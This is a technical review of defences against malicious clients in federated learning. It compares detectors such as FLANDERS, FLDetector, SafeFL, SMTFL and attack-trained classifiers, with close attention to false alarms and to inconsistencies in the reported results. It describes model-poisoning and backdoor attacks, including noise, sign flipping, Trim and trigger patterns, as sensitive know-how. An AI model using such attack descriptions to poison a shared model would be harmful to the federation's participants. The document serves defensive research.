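Two rounds provide very little data for fitting this model. With 500 parameters and 100 clients, A has 250,000 entries and B has 10,000, while two rounds of models contain only 100,000 numbers. Many different forecasts would fit that history equally well, so a good fit to the past is no evidence that the forecast is right.

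### Results with 20% and 80% attackers

Gabrielli and colleagues compared FLANDERS with FLDetector on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). All 100 clients held non-IID data and took part in each of 50 rounds. The GAUSS attack adds random noise, LIE makes small coordinated changes, and OPT and AGR-MM use optimisation to calculate harmful updates. The table gives detection rates, with a range where the rates differ between datasets.

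| Attack | FLANDERS, 20% attackers | FLDetector, 20% attackers | FLANDERS, 80% attackers | FLDetector, 80% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAUSS | 100% | 20–21% | 100% | 80% |
| LIE | 100% | 18–22% | 100% | 80% |
| OPT | 13–100% | 20–22% | 100% | 79–80% |
| AGR-MM | 100% | 19–21% | 100% | 80% |

FLANDERS found every attacker except under the OPT attack when 20% of clients were malicious. In that setting it caught 13% of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100. Picking 20 clients at random would catch 20% on average, so on the first two datasets the malicious models tended to be closer to their forecasts than the honest models were to theirs. OPT was easier to detect when 80% of clients were malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that an attacker with so many clients expects to get past the aggregation rule and makes larger changes.

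In every test, precision equals the detection rate, which happens when a detector flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers. Gabrielli confirms in *FLANDERS*, the documentation of the published code, that the server was given the number of attackers, b, and keeps m − b of the m participating clients. The paper presents independence from b as an advantage of the method and describes an alternative that uses a score threshold. But the reported results measure how well FLANDERS ranks clients when the server already knows how many to remove.

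If the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious, it can misclassify many of them even with a perfect ranking. Suppose there are 100 clients. If 80 are malicious and the server keeps 80, it accepts 60 attackers along with the 20 honest clients. If only 20 are malicious and it keeps 20, it discards 60 of the 80 honest clients, a false-alarm rate of 75%. In an attack-free run with b set to zero, the server keeps everyone, so it can't raise a false alarm however poor the scores are. When there are attackers, the false-alarm rate follows from the detection rate. Under OPT with 20% attackers, the false-alarm rate was about 22% on MNIST and 10.5% on CIFAR-10.

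FLDetector's results match random guessing, which would catch 20% of attackers in the first setting and 80% in the second. This is partly because Gabrielli and colleagues chose a new random set of attackers in every round, reasoning that an attacker can take over an honest client at any time. With 20% attackers, a client that is malicious in the current round would have been malicious in 2.8 of the last ten rounds on average, compared with 1.8 for a client that is now honest, so a ten-round average barely separates the two. FLDetector also predicts from the client's last update, so an honest update that follows a poisoned one looks suspicious too. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLDetector's averaging suits attackers who stay the same, and they name the single shared Hessian as a second weakness when data are highly non-IID. The test therefore shows that FLDetector fails against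 changing attackers, but not how the two systems would compare against fixed ones.

FLANDERS made the shared model much more accurate where detection worked. With 80% attackers on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 0.11–0.21 under plain averaging to 0.75–0.84. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 0.10 to 0.32 or 0.33. When 20% of clients used the OPT attack on MNIST, FLANDERS missed most of them, and accuracy was 0.62 with the filter and 0.63 without it.

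A separate experiment with ten clients, 30% of them malicious, gives an idea of the margins. These are the average anomaly scores on MNIST:

| Attack | Honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| GAUSS | 1.20 | 211.22 |
| LIE | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| OPT | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| AGR-MM | 1.12 | 1.51 |

The GAUSS attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every parameter. Over 500 parameters, this noise has a length of about 10 × √500, or 224, so the score of 211 comes almost entirely from the noise. A simple limit on the size of updates would catch this attack without any forecast. The forecast is more useful against the other three attacks, where the averages are much closer together.

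FLANDERS still made no detection errors when Gabrielli and colleagues reduced the sample from 500 parameters to 100. But they ran that check with 80% attackers, where it had also made no errors with 500 parameters, so the result is little evidence of how a smaller sample would affect the harder case of OPT with 20% attackers.

FLANDERS did worst against an attacker who knew how the server made its forecasts and which parameters it sampled. Against this attacker on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.25 with plain averaging alone and 0.10 with FLANDERS added. A filter that misclassifies clients in this way is worse than no filter because it removes honest updates that would have diluted the malicious ones. When the attacker had to guess which parameters the server sampled, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging changed accuracy by at most 0.02.

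### FL-LTD and the losses that clients report

Both systems need to see each client's model or update. FL-LTD, from Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, bases its verdicts on a single number instead. Each client reports its training loss ℓ, the average error on its own data, and the server calculates the relative change since the previous round:

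rᵢ = |ℓᵢ(t) − ℓᵢ(t−1)| / ℓᵢ(t−1)

The server flags a client if r is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client if r is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, since the client may not really be training. FL-LTD keeps flagged clients in the federation but reduces their weight. For example, with five clients and a penalty factor of 0.1, a single flagged client's weight would fall from 20% to 0.1/4.1, or 2.4%.

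Each flag sets a counter to a fixed number M, and the counter falls by one in every round without a new flag. The weight returns to normal when the counter reaches zero. This stops an attacker from regaining its full influence by pausing for one round, but it also prolongs the effect of false alarms. If an honest client has an independent 5% chance of a false flag in each round and M is 3, its weight is reduced in about 14% of rounds.

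Bhaskar and colleagues tested the system on non-IID MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. The shared model reached 0.84 accuracy, compared with 0.41 under plain averaging. They do not report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, or the threshold values.

The cause of the damage in this experiment is also unclear. The attack consists of reporting altered losses, but plain averaging does not use reported losses, so a false loss alone cannot lower its accuracy to 0.41. Either the malicious client also sent harmful updates, which the paper does not describe, or something else kept accuracy low.

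The malicious client's reported losses fluctuated, which is what the rule detects. If a client reports a false loss that falls at a believable rate, FL-LTD gives its update full weight, whatever the update contains. The server cannot check the reported loss because it has no access to the client's data. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* points out the same problem in systems that rely on clients to evaluate the shared model and report truthfully. A server could instead calculate the loss itself by running each client's model on root data, but honest clients with unusual data would again look suspicious.

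False alarms are also likely late in training. A rise in loss from 0.02 to 0.04 gives r = 1, the same as a rise from 1 to 2, although the smaller rise may be harmless variation in a nearly trained model. The rule exempts low-loss clients from the test for too little change, but not from the test for too much.

### Rare participation and changing data

All three systems rely on the assumption that honest training is predictable. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this by following one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds. They used mutual information to measure how much a client's model in one round reveals about its model in the next. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks, and the largest p-value was below 0.0001. However, they kept the shared model free of poisoning during the test. The test also included only one honest client, so it does not show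 how much predictability varies among honest clients with different data.

FLANDERS needs a recent record of a client to predict its next update. Without one, it scores the client by the distance between the client's model and the current shared model, which is the length of the update. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random in each round, on average only one of the ten also took part in the previous round. The other nine get the fallback score, so the system becomes largely an outlier detector based on length. The server also ranks forecast errors and update lengths in one list. If the forecasts are good, their errors will usually be smaller than whole updates, so the server will tend to discard clients without a recent record first.

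Gabrielli and colleagues accept this limit and recommend FLANDERS for federations of tens to hundreds of organisations. The limit also applies to FLDetector. If a phone has a 1% chance of selection in each round, it needs about 1,000 rounds on average to build up ten scores. Its last update may be 100 rounds old, and by then the shared model has changed so much that a Hessian estimated from recent rounds may no longer apply.

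Changes in a client's data cause prediction errors even if the client takes part in every round. The prediction formula assumes that the client's error function stays the same, so new data produce a jump the server cannot predict. A hospital that replaces a scanner changes its data once, and a ten-round average can absorb the jump, as it did for client B in the example. A phone whose owner types about new subjects every week may be hard to predict in every round. If so, its suspicion score stays high, and averaging over more rounds only strengthens the mistaken evidence against it.

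Faulty equipment can have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, therefore try to use clients' gradient histories to separate malicious clients from unreliable ones. They report that their detector works with up to 47.5% malicious and 10% unreliable clients. A server that can make this distinction could, for instance, expel malicious clients and only reduce the weight of unreliable ones.

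## False alarms in a 2025 comparison of detectors

The most direct way to count false alarms is to run a detector when every client is honest, because every client it flags is then a false alarm. Dou and colleagues did this when they compared their own system, SafeFL, with seven earlier detectors. On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of honest clients, FLDetector 35% and FLTrust 18%, averaged over all rounds.

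### Results without an attack

Besides FLDetector, the comparison includes six rivals that rely on other signals:

- FLAME clusters the clients' models and removes those that look malicious, then limits the size of the others and adds random noise.

- FLTrust trains a model on root data and accepts only clients whose models move in broadly the same direction.
- DeepSight looks for backdoor attackers in the parameters of the output layer and in signs that a client's training data are unusually uniform.
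- BackdoorIndicator plants an extra task in the shared model, using images unrelated to the main task, and flags clients whose returned models still do too well on it.
- FreqFed breaks each model's weights down into frequencies, as one might a sound recording, and removes models with an abnormal pattern.
- FedREDefense tries to reproduce each client's model from a small artificial dataset and flags the client if the error is large.

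Dou and colleagues used 100 clients for CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 300 for FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes) and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). All clients took part in every round, and their data were moderately uneven. The false-alarm rates below are 100% minus the reported accuracy. SafeFL has two variants, ML and CL.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
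|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 43% | 39% | 35% | 44% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 48% | 37% | 41% | 32% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 23% | 11% | 25% | 17% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 11% |
| FedREDefense | 22% | 7% | 9% | 24% | 26% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 7% | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 3% | 7% | 8% | 2% |
| SafeFL-ML | 6% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

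Even low false-alarm rates can produce many false flags over a full training run. On Tiny-ImageNet, SafeFL-CL's 2% rate means it wrongly flags about eight of the 400 honest clients in every round. A reported rate of 0% may not be exactly zero, because the accuracies are given to only two decimals. A true rate of 0.4% would round to zero but produce 600 false flags over CIFAR-10's 1,500 rounds.

The shared model's accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. On MNIST, FLDetector flagged nearly half of the honest clients, and the model still reached 0.96, compared with 0.98 under the best detectors. On CIFAR-10, DeepSight flagged no clients, but the model reached only 0.75, while plain averaging reached 0.85. FedREDefense flagged 22%, and the model reached 0.81.

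The presence of attackers can also make a detector look better than it is. Dou and colleagues varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10 using the Trim attack, an untargeted attack designed against the trimmed mean. FLDetector's accuracy rose from 65% with no attackers to 96% with ten among 100 clients. FLAME's rose more gradually, from 57% with no attackers to 81% with 40. Both detectors divide clients into groups. Obvious attackers form a group that is easy to separate from the rest, but when there are no attackers, any division separates honest clients from one another.

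FLDetector's Gap statistic is meant to prevent false alarms, but the ones it raised suggest that honest clients often formed several groups on their own. DeepSight had the opposite pattern, flagging no honest clients on CIFAR-10 without an attack but 12% of them when 30 attackers sent enlarged backdoor updates.

Privacy protection also causes false alarms. In another test, clients added random noise to their models before sending them, to make their data harder to infer. With enough noise to lower plain averaging's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack rose from 0% to 5% for SafeFL-CL, from 0% to 14% for DeepSight and from 5% to 17% for BackdoorIndicator.

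### A synthetic dataset as a test

SafeFL scores clients by their models' errors on a test dataset that the server generates itself. Unlike FLTrust, it doesn't need clean data that resemble the clients' own.

For the first 25 rounds (30 on STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), the server sorts the clients' models into clusters with k-means and averages only the largest cluster. It saves the shared model from each round. It then creates 100 artificial examples, with inputs X and labels Y, and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the saved changes in the model:

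min over X, Y of ‖ŵ − w₍α₊Δ₎‖²

Here w₍α₊Δ₎ is the shared model saved Δ rounds after round α. The server gets ŵ by training the model saved in round α for Δ steps on the artificial examples. It repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, each time picking α at random and changing X and Y slightly to reduce the distance. Dou and colleagues set Δ to 15, so 25 saved models provide only ten possible starting points.

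Synthetic data can work without looking like real data, as an example with a one-parameter model shows. Suppose the parameter is w, the synthetic dataset is a single number x, the error is (w − x)², and one training step moves w by 0.2 × (x − w). If the real shared model moved from 0 to 1, the server must choose x so that 0.2x = 1, which gives x = 5. The number 5 may not occur in any client's data, but training on it produces the same move. An honest client whose model is at 1 then has an error of 16, while an attacker whose model is at −1 has an error of 36. An honest client with unusual data whose model reached only 0.5 has an error of 20.25, so it looks slightly suspicious.

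Once the synthetic dataset is ready, the server calculates the error of every client's model on it in each round. SafeFL-ML flags the clients whose error is above the median and gives more weight to those with the lowest errors. SafeFL-CL clusters the errors, keeps the largest cluster and flags everyone else. In both variants, the server ignores the flagged clients' models for that round only, because attackers may not attack in every round and some flagged clients may be honest.

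SafeFL still needs honest clients to form the largest cluster in the early rounds, because the server builds its test from that cluster's models. The clustering also leaves out some honest clients even without an attack, as in GShield's safe rounds, so the synthetic data may reflect only typical clients. The reported averages would hardly show these exclusions, because those 25 rounds are less than 2% of the training on CIFAR-10.

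The choice of clustering methods greatly affects accuracy. Dou and colleagues tested four combinations of methods for the two clustering steps on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious. Under the Trim attack, the combination they adopted had an accuracy of 1.00, while the worst had 0.70, the same as a detector that flags no clients.

### Two mislabelled columns

Dou and colleagues also report a false positive rate and a false negative rate for every test with attackers. They define these in the usual way, as the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. But with 30% malicious clients the three measures must satisfy

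accuracy = 1 − (0.7 × false-alarm rate + 0.3 × miss rate)

and the reported values do so only if the two rates trade places:

| Test | Reported accuracy | "False positive rate" | "False negative rate" | Accuracy implied as labelled | Accuracy implied if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, CIFAR-10, Trim | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| DeepSight, CIFAR-10, Trim and split backdoor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
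| FLTrust, FEMNIST, enlarged backdoor | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| FLDetector, STL-10, Trim and split backdoor | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the labels were correct, the last row would mean that FLDetector flagged every client, honest or malicious, which would give an accuracy of 0.30. The reported accuracy is 0.70, which means that it flagged no clients and missed all the attackers.

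The likely cause is that the calculation treated honest clients as the "positive" class. A false positive would then be an attacker that the detector missed. This fits FLDetector's reported precision of 0.70 in the same test, which is the share of honest clients among those it accepted. FLAME's precision under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10 is 0.95 by this definition, but only about 58% of its flags were correct, since it flagged roughly 27 of the 30 attackers and 20 of the 70 honest clients.

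The mistake affects the paper's discussion of its results, and the paper carries a conference publication notice but no correction. Dou and colleagues cite rates of 0.45, 0.39 and 0.27 for DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator and FedREDefense as evidence that these detectors misjudge many honest clients, but those are miss rates. The false-alarm rates in that test were 0.16, 0.15 and 0.23. The mistake does not affect the attack-free rates in the first table, which come from accuracy alone.

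These are the CIFAR-10 results for two attacks, with the columns swapped back. In the first, attackers enlarge their backdoor updates. In the second, they know the server's aggregation rule and the other clients' models.

| Detector | False alarms, enlarged backdoor | Misses, enlarged backdoor | False alarms, informed attacker | Misses, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 20% | 7% | 18% | 34% |
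| FLDetector | 0% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 41% | 27% | 37% |
| DeepSight | 12% | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 9% | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| FreqFed | 16% | 17% | 14% | 27% |
| FedREDefense | 13% | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| SafeFL-ML | 12% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

FLDetector made no errors against the enlarged backdoor, but it flagged 35% of honest clients on the same dataset when there was no attack. Testing it only against this attack would have missed those false alarms. FLTrust flagged 18% of honest clients with or without the attack, probably because it compares each client with the server's own model rather than with other clients.

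### How far to trust the comparison

SafeFL-ML's reported results are incompatible with its description. Dou and colleagues write that it flags half of the clients in every round, however close their errors are to the median. Without an attack, its accuracy therefore cannot be much above 0.50, yet they report 0.92 to 0.99. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it could at best flag all 30 along with 20 honest clients, for an accuracy of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 29%. They report accuracies of 0.87 to 1.00 with 30% attackers.

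A different rule might explain part of the gap, such as one that labels a client malicious only if its error is above the median in most rounds. With 30 attackers, an honest client's error would be above the median in about 29% of rounds on average, so most honest clients would not be labelled malicious. Without attackers, the average would be 50%, and many honest clients would still be labelled malicious. The experiments probably used a different rule from the one in the paper.

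The formula for SafeFL-ML's weights also contains a mistake. It divides by a sum over all clients, but only half of them receive any weight, so the weights add up to less than one. Because the server averages whole models, this would shrink the shared model's parameters in every round and ruin the training, so the code presumably does something else.

None of this directly concerns SafeFL-CL, but its results, the best in the comparison, come from the same experiments. Those experiments show other signs of carelessness. In the tests with different numbers of clients, the results for two combined attacks are almost identical for all nine detectors. For one of these attacks, FLAME's accuracy with 100 clients is 0.81, but it is 0.89 in the main results for the same setting. The numbers for one attack have probably overwritten those for the other.

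Dou and colleagues were also comparing their own system with its rivals. They chose SafeFL-CL's clustering methods using the same attacks as in the comparison, and they report no similar search for the other detectors. A detector's false-alarm rate depends heavily on its settings, and a system's builders usually know it best. This does not mean that Dou and colleagues set out to make the rivals look bad, and one of them, Minghong Fang, had co-written both FLTrust and FedREDefense.

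The choice of attacks also put some rival detectors at a disadvantage. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator are designed to detect backdoors, but half of the six main attacks were wholly or partly untargeted. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator's accuracy was 1.00 against a split backdoor but 0.73 against the Trim attack, barely better than flagging nobody. The attack-free results are fairer in this respect, because no detector should flag honest clients, whatever attacks it was designed to detect.

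### Very uneven data

The comparison is less informative about false alarms when clients hold very different data. Dou and colleagues control the unevenness with q, the share of each class's images that goes to one particular group of clients. With ten classes, q = 0.1 divides the images evenly and q = 0.9 is highly uneven. On CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack, FLDetector's accuracy rose from 0.89 at q = 0.1 to 1.00 at q = 0.9. Yet they say FLDetector is sensitive because it has trouble with uneven data, and elsewhere they describe q = 0.1 as extremely uneven, so either the explanation or the scale is reversed.

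In a second, clearer test, each client held images from only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 30% of clients were malicious. SafeFL-CL's accuracy was 0.97 under the Trim attack and 0.92 against the informed attacker. Even if all its errors were false alarms, it would have flagged at most about 4% and 11% of honest clients. FLAME scored 0.67 against the informed attacker and BackdoorIndicator 0.65 under the Trim attack, both below the 0.70 that a detector would score by flagging nobody. But Dou and colleagues do not report detection in this setting without an attack, when honest clients with unusual data would be most at risk of being flagged.

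*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about this risk from a separate system, which places clients in new groups of three every round. Each group combines its updates before sending them, so the server receives only the total. If adding that total lowers the shared model's accuracy by more than a set amount, all three clients lose a point. If it raises accuracy by more than that amount, they each gain a point. Smaller changes don't affect their scores. The server permanently removes any client whose score falls below a threshold.

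This method penalizes honest clients when they are grouped with malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues used 150 clients and, judging by their percentages, 37 were malicious and 113 honest. With random grouping, an honest client shares its group with at least one attacker in about 44% of rounds. An attacker is in such a group every round, so scores should separate attackers from honest clients over several rounds. The method also has no fixed quota of flags, so no client loses a point if no update harms the model.

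At the recommended threshold of six points, the server removed every attacker on all four datasets. It also removed between 0% and 4.4% of the honest clients, or at most five of the 113. A threshold of four points raised the maximum to 10.6%, or 12 clients, while eight points lowered it to 1%. At eight points, the server still removed every attacker but took longer to do so. These rates count honest clients removed over all of training, so they are not comparable with the per-round rates in SafeFL's experiments.

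All of these figures come from moderately uneven data. Zhao and colleagues report that the server misjudged more honest clients when the data were very uneven, but they show the rate only in a graph. The errors probably increased because honest clients with data from only a few classes can make the shared model worse at the others, so their groups may lose points even when they contain no attacker.

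### Testing for an attack first

If attacks are rare, a server could avoid many false alarms by looking for individual attackers only when there are signs of an attack. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) propose a two-stage detector for this reason in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*. They argue that most real training rounds are free of attacks, so a defence that discards good updates in every round may do more harm than good.

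In the first stage, the server uses cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, to compare each client's model with the previous round's shared model and with the same client's model from that round. If any similarity is below a threshold γ, the server begins the second stage. Otherwise, it accepts all clients. To save time and storage, it compares only the second-to-last layer, which in one of the test models has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters.

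In the second stage, the server measures how far each client's model is from the previous round's average model and flags the client if this distance is above μ + λσ. FedNIA uses the same formula with λ = 2, but here λ is 0.5 in most tests. If honest clients' distances were normally distributed, a λ of 0.5 would flag about 31% of honest clients in an attack-free round, so the first stage has to prevent nearly all the false alarms. If the first stage wrongly reported an attack in one attack-free round in ten, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 3%.

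With γ at 0.5, the first stage judged at least 93% of rounds correctly in a test with ten clients, four of them malicious. The test may not have included any attack-free rounds. If it included none, the 93% measures only how often the server noticed an attack, and the first stage's false-alarm rate is unknown. Han and colleagues do not publish a false-alarm rate for the whole system, but they report that the second stage produced no false positives or false negatives when 40% of clients were malicious and sent random weights.

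False alarms should become more common in larger federations, because a single low similarity is enough to start the second stage. If each honest client had an independent 1% chance of a low similarity, the second stage would start in about 10% of attack-free rounds with ten clients and 63% with 100. The overall false-alarm rate with 100 clients would then be about 20%. An honest client whose data always make its model very different from the shared one could trigger the second stage in every round, and the distance rule would probably flag that client.

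A preliminary test for signs of an attack is not enough by itself to prevent false alarms. FLDetector runs one too before it flags any client, yet it had false-alarm rates of 32% to 48% in attack-free training. A preliminary test can also cause misses, because when it wrongly clears a round, every attacker in that round gets through. Han and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

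The second stage's λ is also hard to set. Han and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2 for label flipping with one attacker among ten clients. At 2, the rule can flag at most a fifth of the clients, the same limit as FedNIA's, so with four attackers among ten it would miss at least two. At 0.5, it can catch all four but is much more likely to flag honest clients when there is only one attacker or none. To choose between the settings, the server would need to know roughly how many attackers there are, but the first stage only indicates that there may be some.

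## Classifiers trained on simulated attacks

Detectors that learn only from honest updates, such as *GShield*, can mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. Labelled examples of honest and malicious updates would help, and the server can generate them itself. It divides some data among simulated clients, makes a few of them attack, and labels each update as honest or malicious. A classifier can then learn to tell the two apart.

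Wan and Chen (2021) illustrated the advantage on artificial data in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*. Each example was a set of ten points with 30 features. The outliers differed from the other points only in the first ten features, and the last ten were noise. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, did not clearly separate the outliers from the other points. A neural network trained on 2,048 labelled sets did separate them, and it relied mainly on the features that mattered.

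### Attack-adaptive aggregation

For real updates, the server needs a test set that doesn't overlap with the clients' data. For each attack, it runs three full simulations of federated training on this set, using the updates from two for training and those from the third for validation.

The server first shortens the updates with PCA, one layer at a time. It keeps as many components as there are clients, so with ten clients, each client's update to a layer becomes ten numbers. This loses no information about how the clients differ, because ten updates can span at most ten directions.

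An attention network then scores the updates:

1. The server takes the median of the updates, coordinate by coordinate, as a first estimate q of the honest average.
2. Two small neural networks, Q and K, convert the estimate and each update xᵢ into vectors. The cosine similarity of Q(q) and K(xᵢ) is the client's score sᵢ, ideally near +1 for honest clients and −1 for attackers.
3. The scores become weights, wᵢ = exp(c sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c sⱼ), with c set to 10.
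4. Any weight below half of an equal share becomes zero.
5. The weighted sum of the updates replaces q, and the process repeats, five times in training.

Since q depends on all the updates, each client's score depends on what the others send. Small differences in score also have large effects. If nine of ten clients score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.8, the tenth's weight is 3.9%, which is below the 5% cut-off, so it loses all influence. An honest client with slightly unusual data could lose its influence in the same way.

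Training adjusts Q and K to bring the final estimate as close as possible to the average of the honest updates, which the server can compute in a simulation. The network therefore learns to combine updates rather than classify them, although giving an update zero weight effectively flags it as malicious. Wan and Chen report that the network kept most honest clients on the image tasks, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

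They tested the system with ten clients, one to four of them malicious, and moderately uneven data. The shared models were a small image classifier for MNIST, the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a recurrent network for film reviews. The attacks were sign flipping, label flipping and a backdoor triggered by a pattern of red pixels.

With four backdoor attackers on CIFAR-10, the method held backdoor accuracy to 13%, compared with 91% under plain averaging. The best competing defense, FoolsGold, which distrusts clients whose updates are too similar to one another, held it to 45%. But the 13% comes from a network trained on that same backdoor and no other attack, so it shows only how well the method handles an attack known in advance.

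This result depended on the attention mechanism. When Wan and Chen replaced it with an ordinary neural network, backdoor accuracy averaged 78% across tests with one to four attackers, almost the same as under plain averaging. That network had overfitted to the order of the clients in the training data, so it could not recognise attackers in a different order.

### Supervised anomaly detection

Quan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection*, built a classifier that assesses each update separately. The server holds 5% of the original training data and adds backdoor triggers to a copy of it. It trains local models on the clean and poisoned versions and labels the resulting updates. The classifier is a fully connected network with layers of 256, 128, 128 and 2 neurons, and its input is a single convolution layer of ResNet-18, which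 Quan and colleagues picked at random. During live training, the server discards every update classified as malicious and averages the rest.

This method doesn't need an honest majority, because it doesn't compare clients with one another. In tests on CIFAR-10, it still blocked the backdoor when more than 30% of clients were attackers. Krum, the median and the autoencoder from *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* all failed at that level.

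The small server dataset could cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, while 100 clients sharing the rest would have 475 each. The server therefore has enough images to simulate only about five clients of that size and must reuse images to simulate more. The simulated honest updates would then probably be more alike than real ones, and the classifier might mistake ordinary variation for an attack. Uneven data across clients would make this problem worse, and Quan and colleagues do not mention testing it.

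They measure detection by the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 to 0.97 on MNIST and 0.96 to 0.98 on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Backdoor accuracy was 10–12%, about chance level for ten classes.

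The AUC covers all possible thresholds, but a working server has to choose one. Quan and colleagues do not report the detection and false-alarm rates at their threshold. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 would allow a 95% detection rate with a 5% false-alarm rate. At an AUC of 0.96, the same detection rate would come with a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

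They discuss only one setting, a 20% false-alarm rate, at which the detector still caught most updates from attackers who knew how it worked. With 80 honest clients, that rate means 16 false flags per round. These attackers lowered the AUC after 100 rounds from 0.99 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.98 to 0.92 on SVHN, despite the server's added countermeasures.

### Results on held-out attacks

Both papers include tests in which something was absent from training:

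| | Wan and Chen | Quan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | One backdoor pattern, or sign flipping | One of three backdoor triggers |
| Held-out attacks | The pattern moved or respaced; sign flipping or the backdoor, whichever was not used in training | The other two triggers |
| Held-out datasets | CIFAR-100, after training on CIFAR-10 | None |
| Held-out model architectures | None | None |

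For their main results, Quan and colleagues tested the detector on a trigger it had not seen in training. The training images had a random patch, called a watermark, and the test images had random patterns in the corners. On MNIST, they also tried every pairing of these two triggers and a third that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. The AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 when the trigger was the same in training and testing, and 0.96 to 0.98 when it was different. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection would rise from 5% or less to between 10% and 20%. All three attacks are image backdoors, so these results do not show whether the detector would detect an untargeted attack.

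Wan and Chen found that their defence worked against moved or respaced patterns when one or two of ten clients were malicious, but not well enough when three or four were. One unfamiliar update stands out from the other nine. When several clients send similar unfamiliar updates, the network may treat the difference as natural variation, such as images with an object in the same corner as the pattern. The defence also transferred better to CIFAR-100 and to a federation of 100 clients when the share of attackers was low.

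The harder test was to train the network on one type of attack and use it against another. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Backdoor accuracy, 1–3 attackers | Backdoor accuracy, 4 attackers | Model accuracy under sign flipping, 1–3 attackers | Model accuracy under sign flipping, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6–7% | 13% | 67–70% | 60% |
| Sign flipping | 9–10% | 34% | 68–71% | 67% |
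| Both | 8–13% | 38% | 67–71% | 45% |

With up to three attackers, training on a different attack from the one being detected made little difference. Wan and Chen attribute this to sign flipping changing every parameter, so that a network trained on it also uses the parameters that a backdoor changes. The network trained on the backdoor relied most on a few late layers, which sign flipping also alters. These two attacks therefore overlap more than an arbitrary pair might.

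With four attackers, the network trained on both attacks did worse against each attack than a network trained only on the other. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the gap between 34% and 38% may be chance, but the gap between 60% and 45% is less likely to be. Wan and Chen suggest that learning to catch one attack can raise false alarms under the other, which makes the network more cautious about rejecting anyone.

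No one appears to have retested either system in 2025 or 2026, and Dou and colleagues left both out of their comparison. However, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) tested a similar idea for federated prompt learning in *SABRE-FL*. In this setting, all clients use a fixed copy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and train only a short set of numbers that serves as its text prompt.

Each client also sends the server embeddings, which are the vectors CLIP produces from the client's images. A small classifier labels each embedding as clean or triggered, and the server excludes the clients with the most embeddings labeled as triggered. Khan and colleagues trained the classifier once, on a general collection of object photographs, and tested it on five other datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft and food. It labeled more than 90% of the embeddings correctly.

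With 25% attackers, backdoor accuracy on the aircraft images fell from 94% without a defence to 8%. In a larger test with 32 clients, it fell only from 90% to 25%. The classifier had not seen the dataset in training, but it had seen the same type of trigger, a faint noise pattern. The results therefore show that it can recognise a known attack on unfamiliar images, but they do not test it on a new attack. The server also excludes a preset number of clients per round, so, like Multi-Krum, it discards honest clients whenever there are fewer attackers than that.

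### Why training on several attacks is not meta-learning

Like a meta-learned classifier, a classifier trained on several attacks learns from a collection of tasks. Ordinary training minimises Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ), the total error on the known attacks with the parameters θ as they are, whereas MAML minimises the error after adaptation. Ordinary training therefore does not favour parameters that adapt quickly to another attack, and the classifiers described here do not adapt at all during live training.

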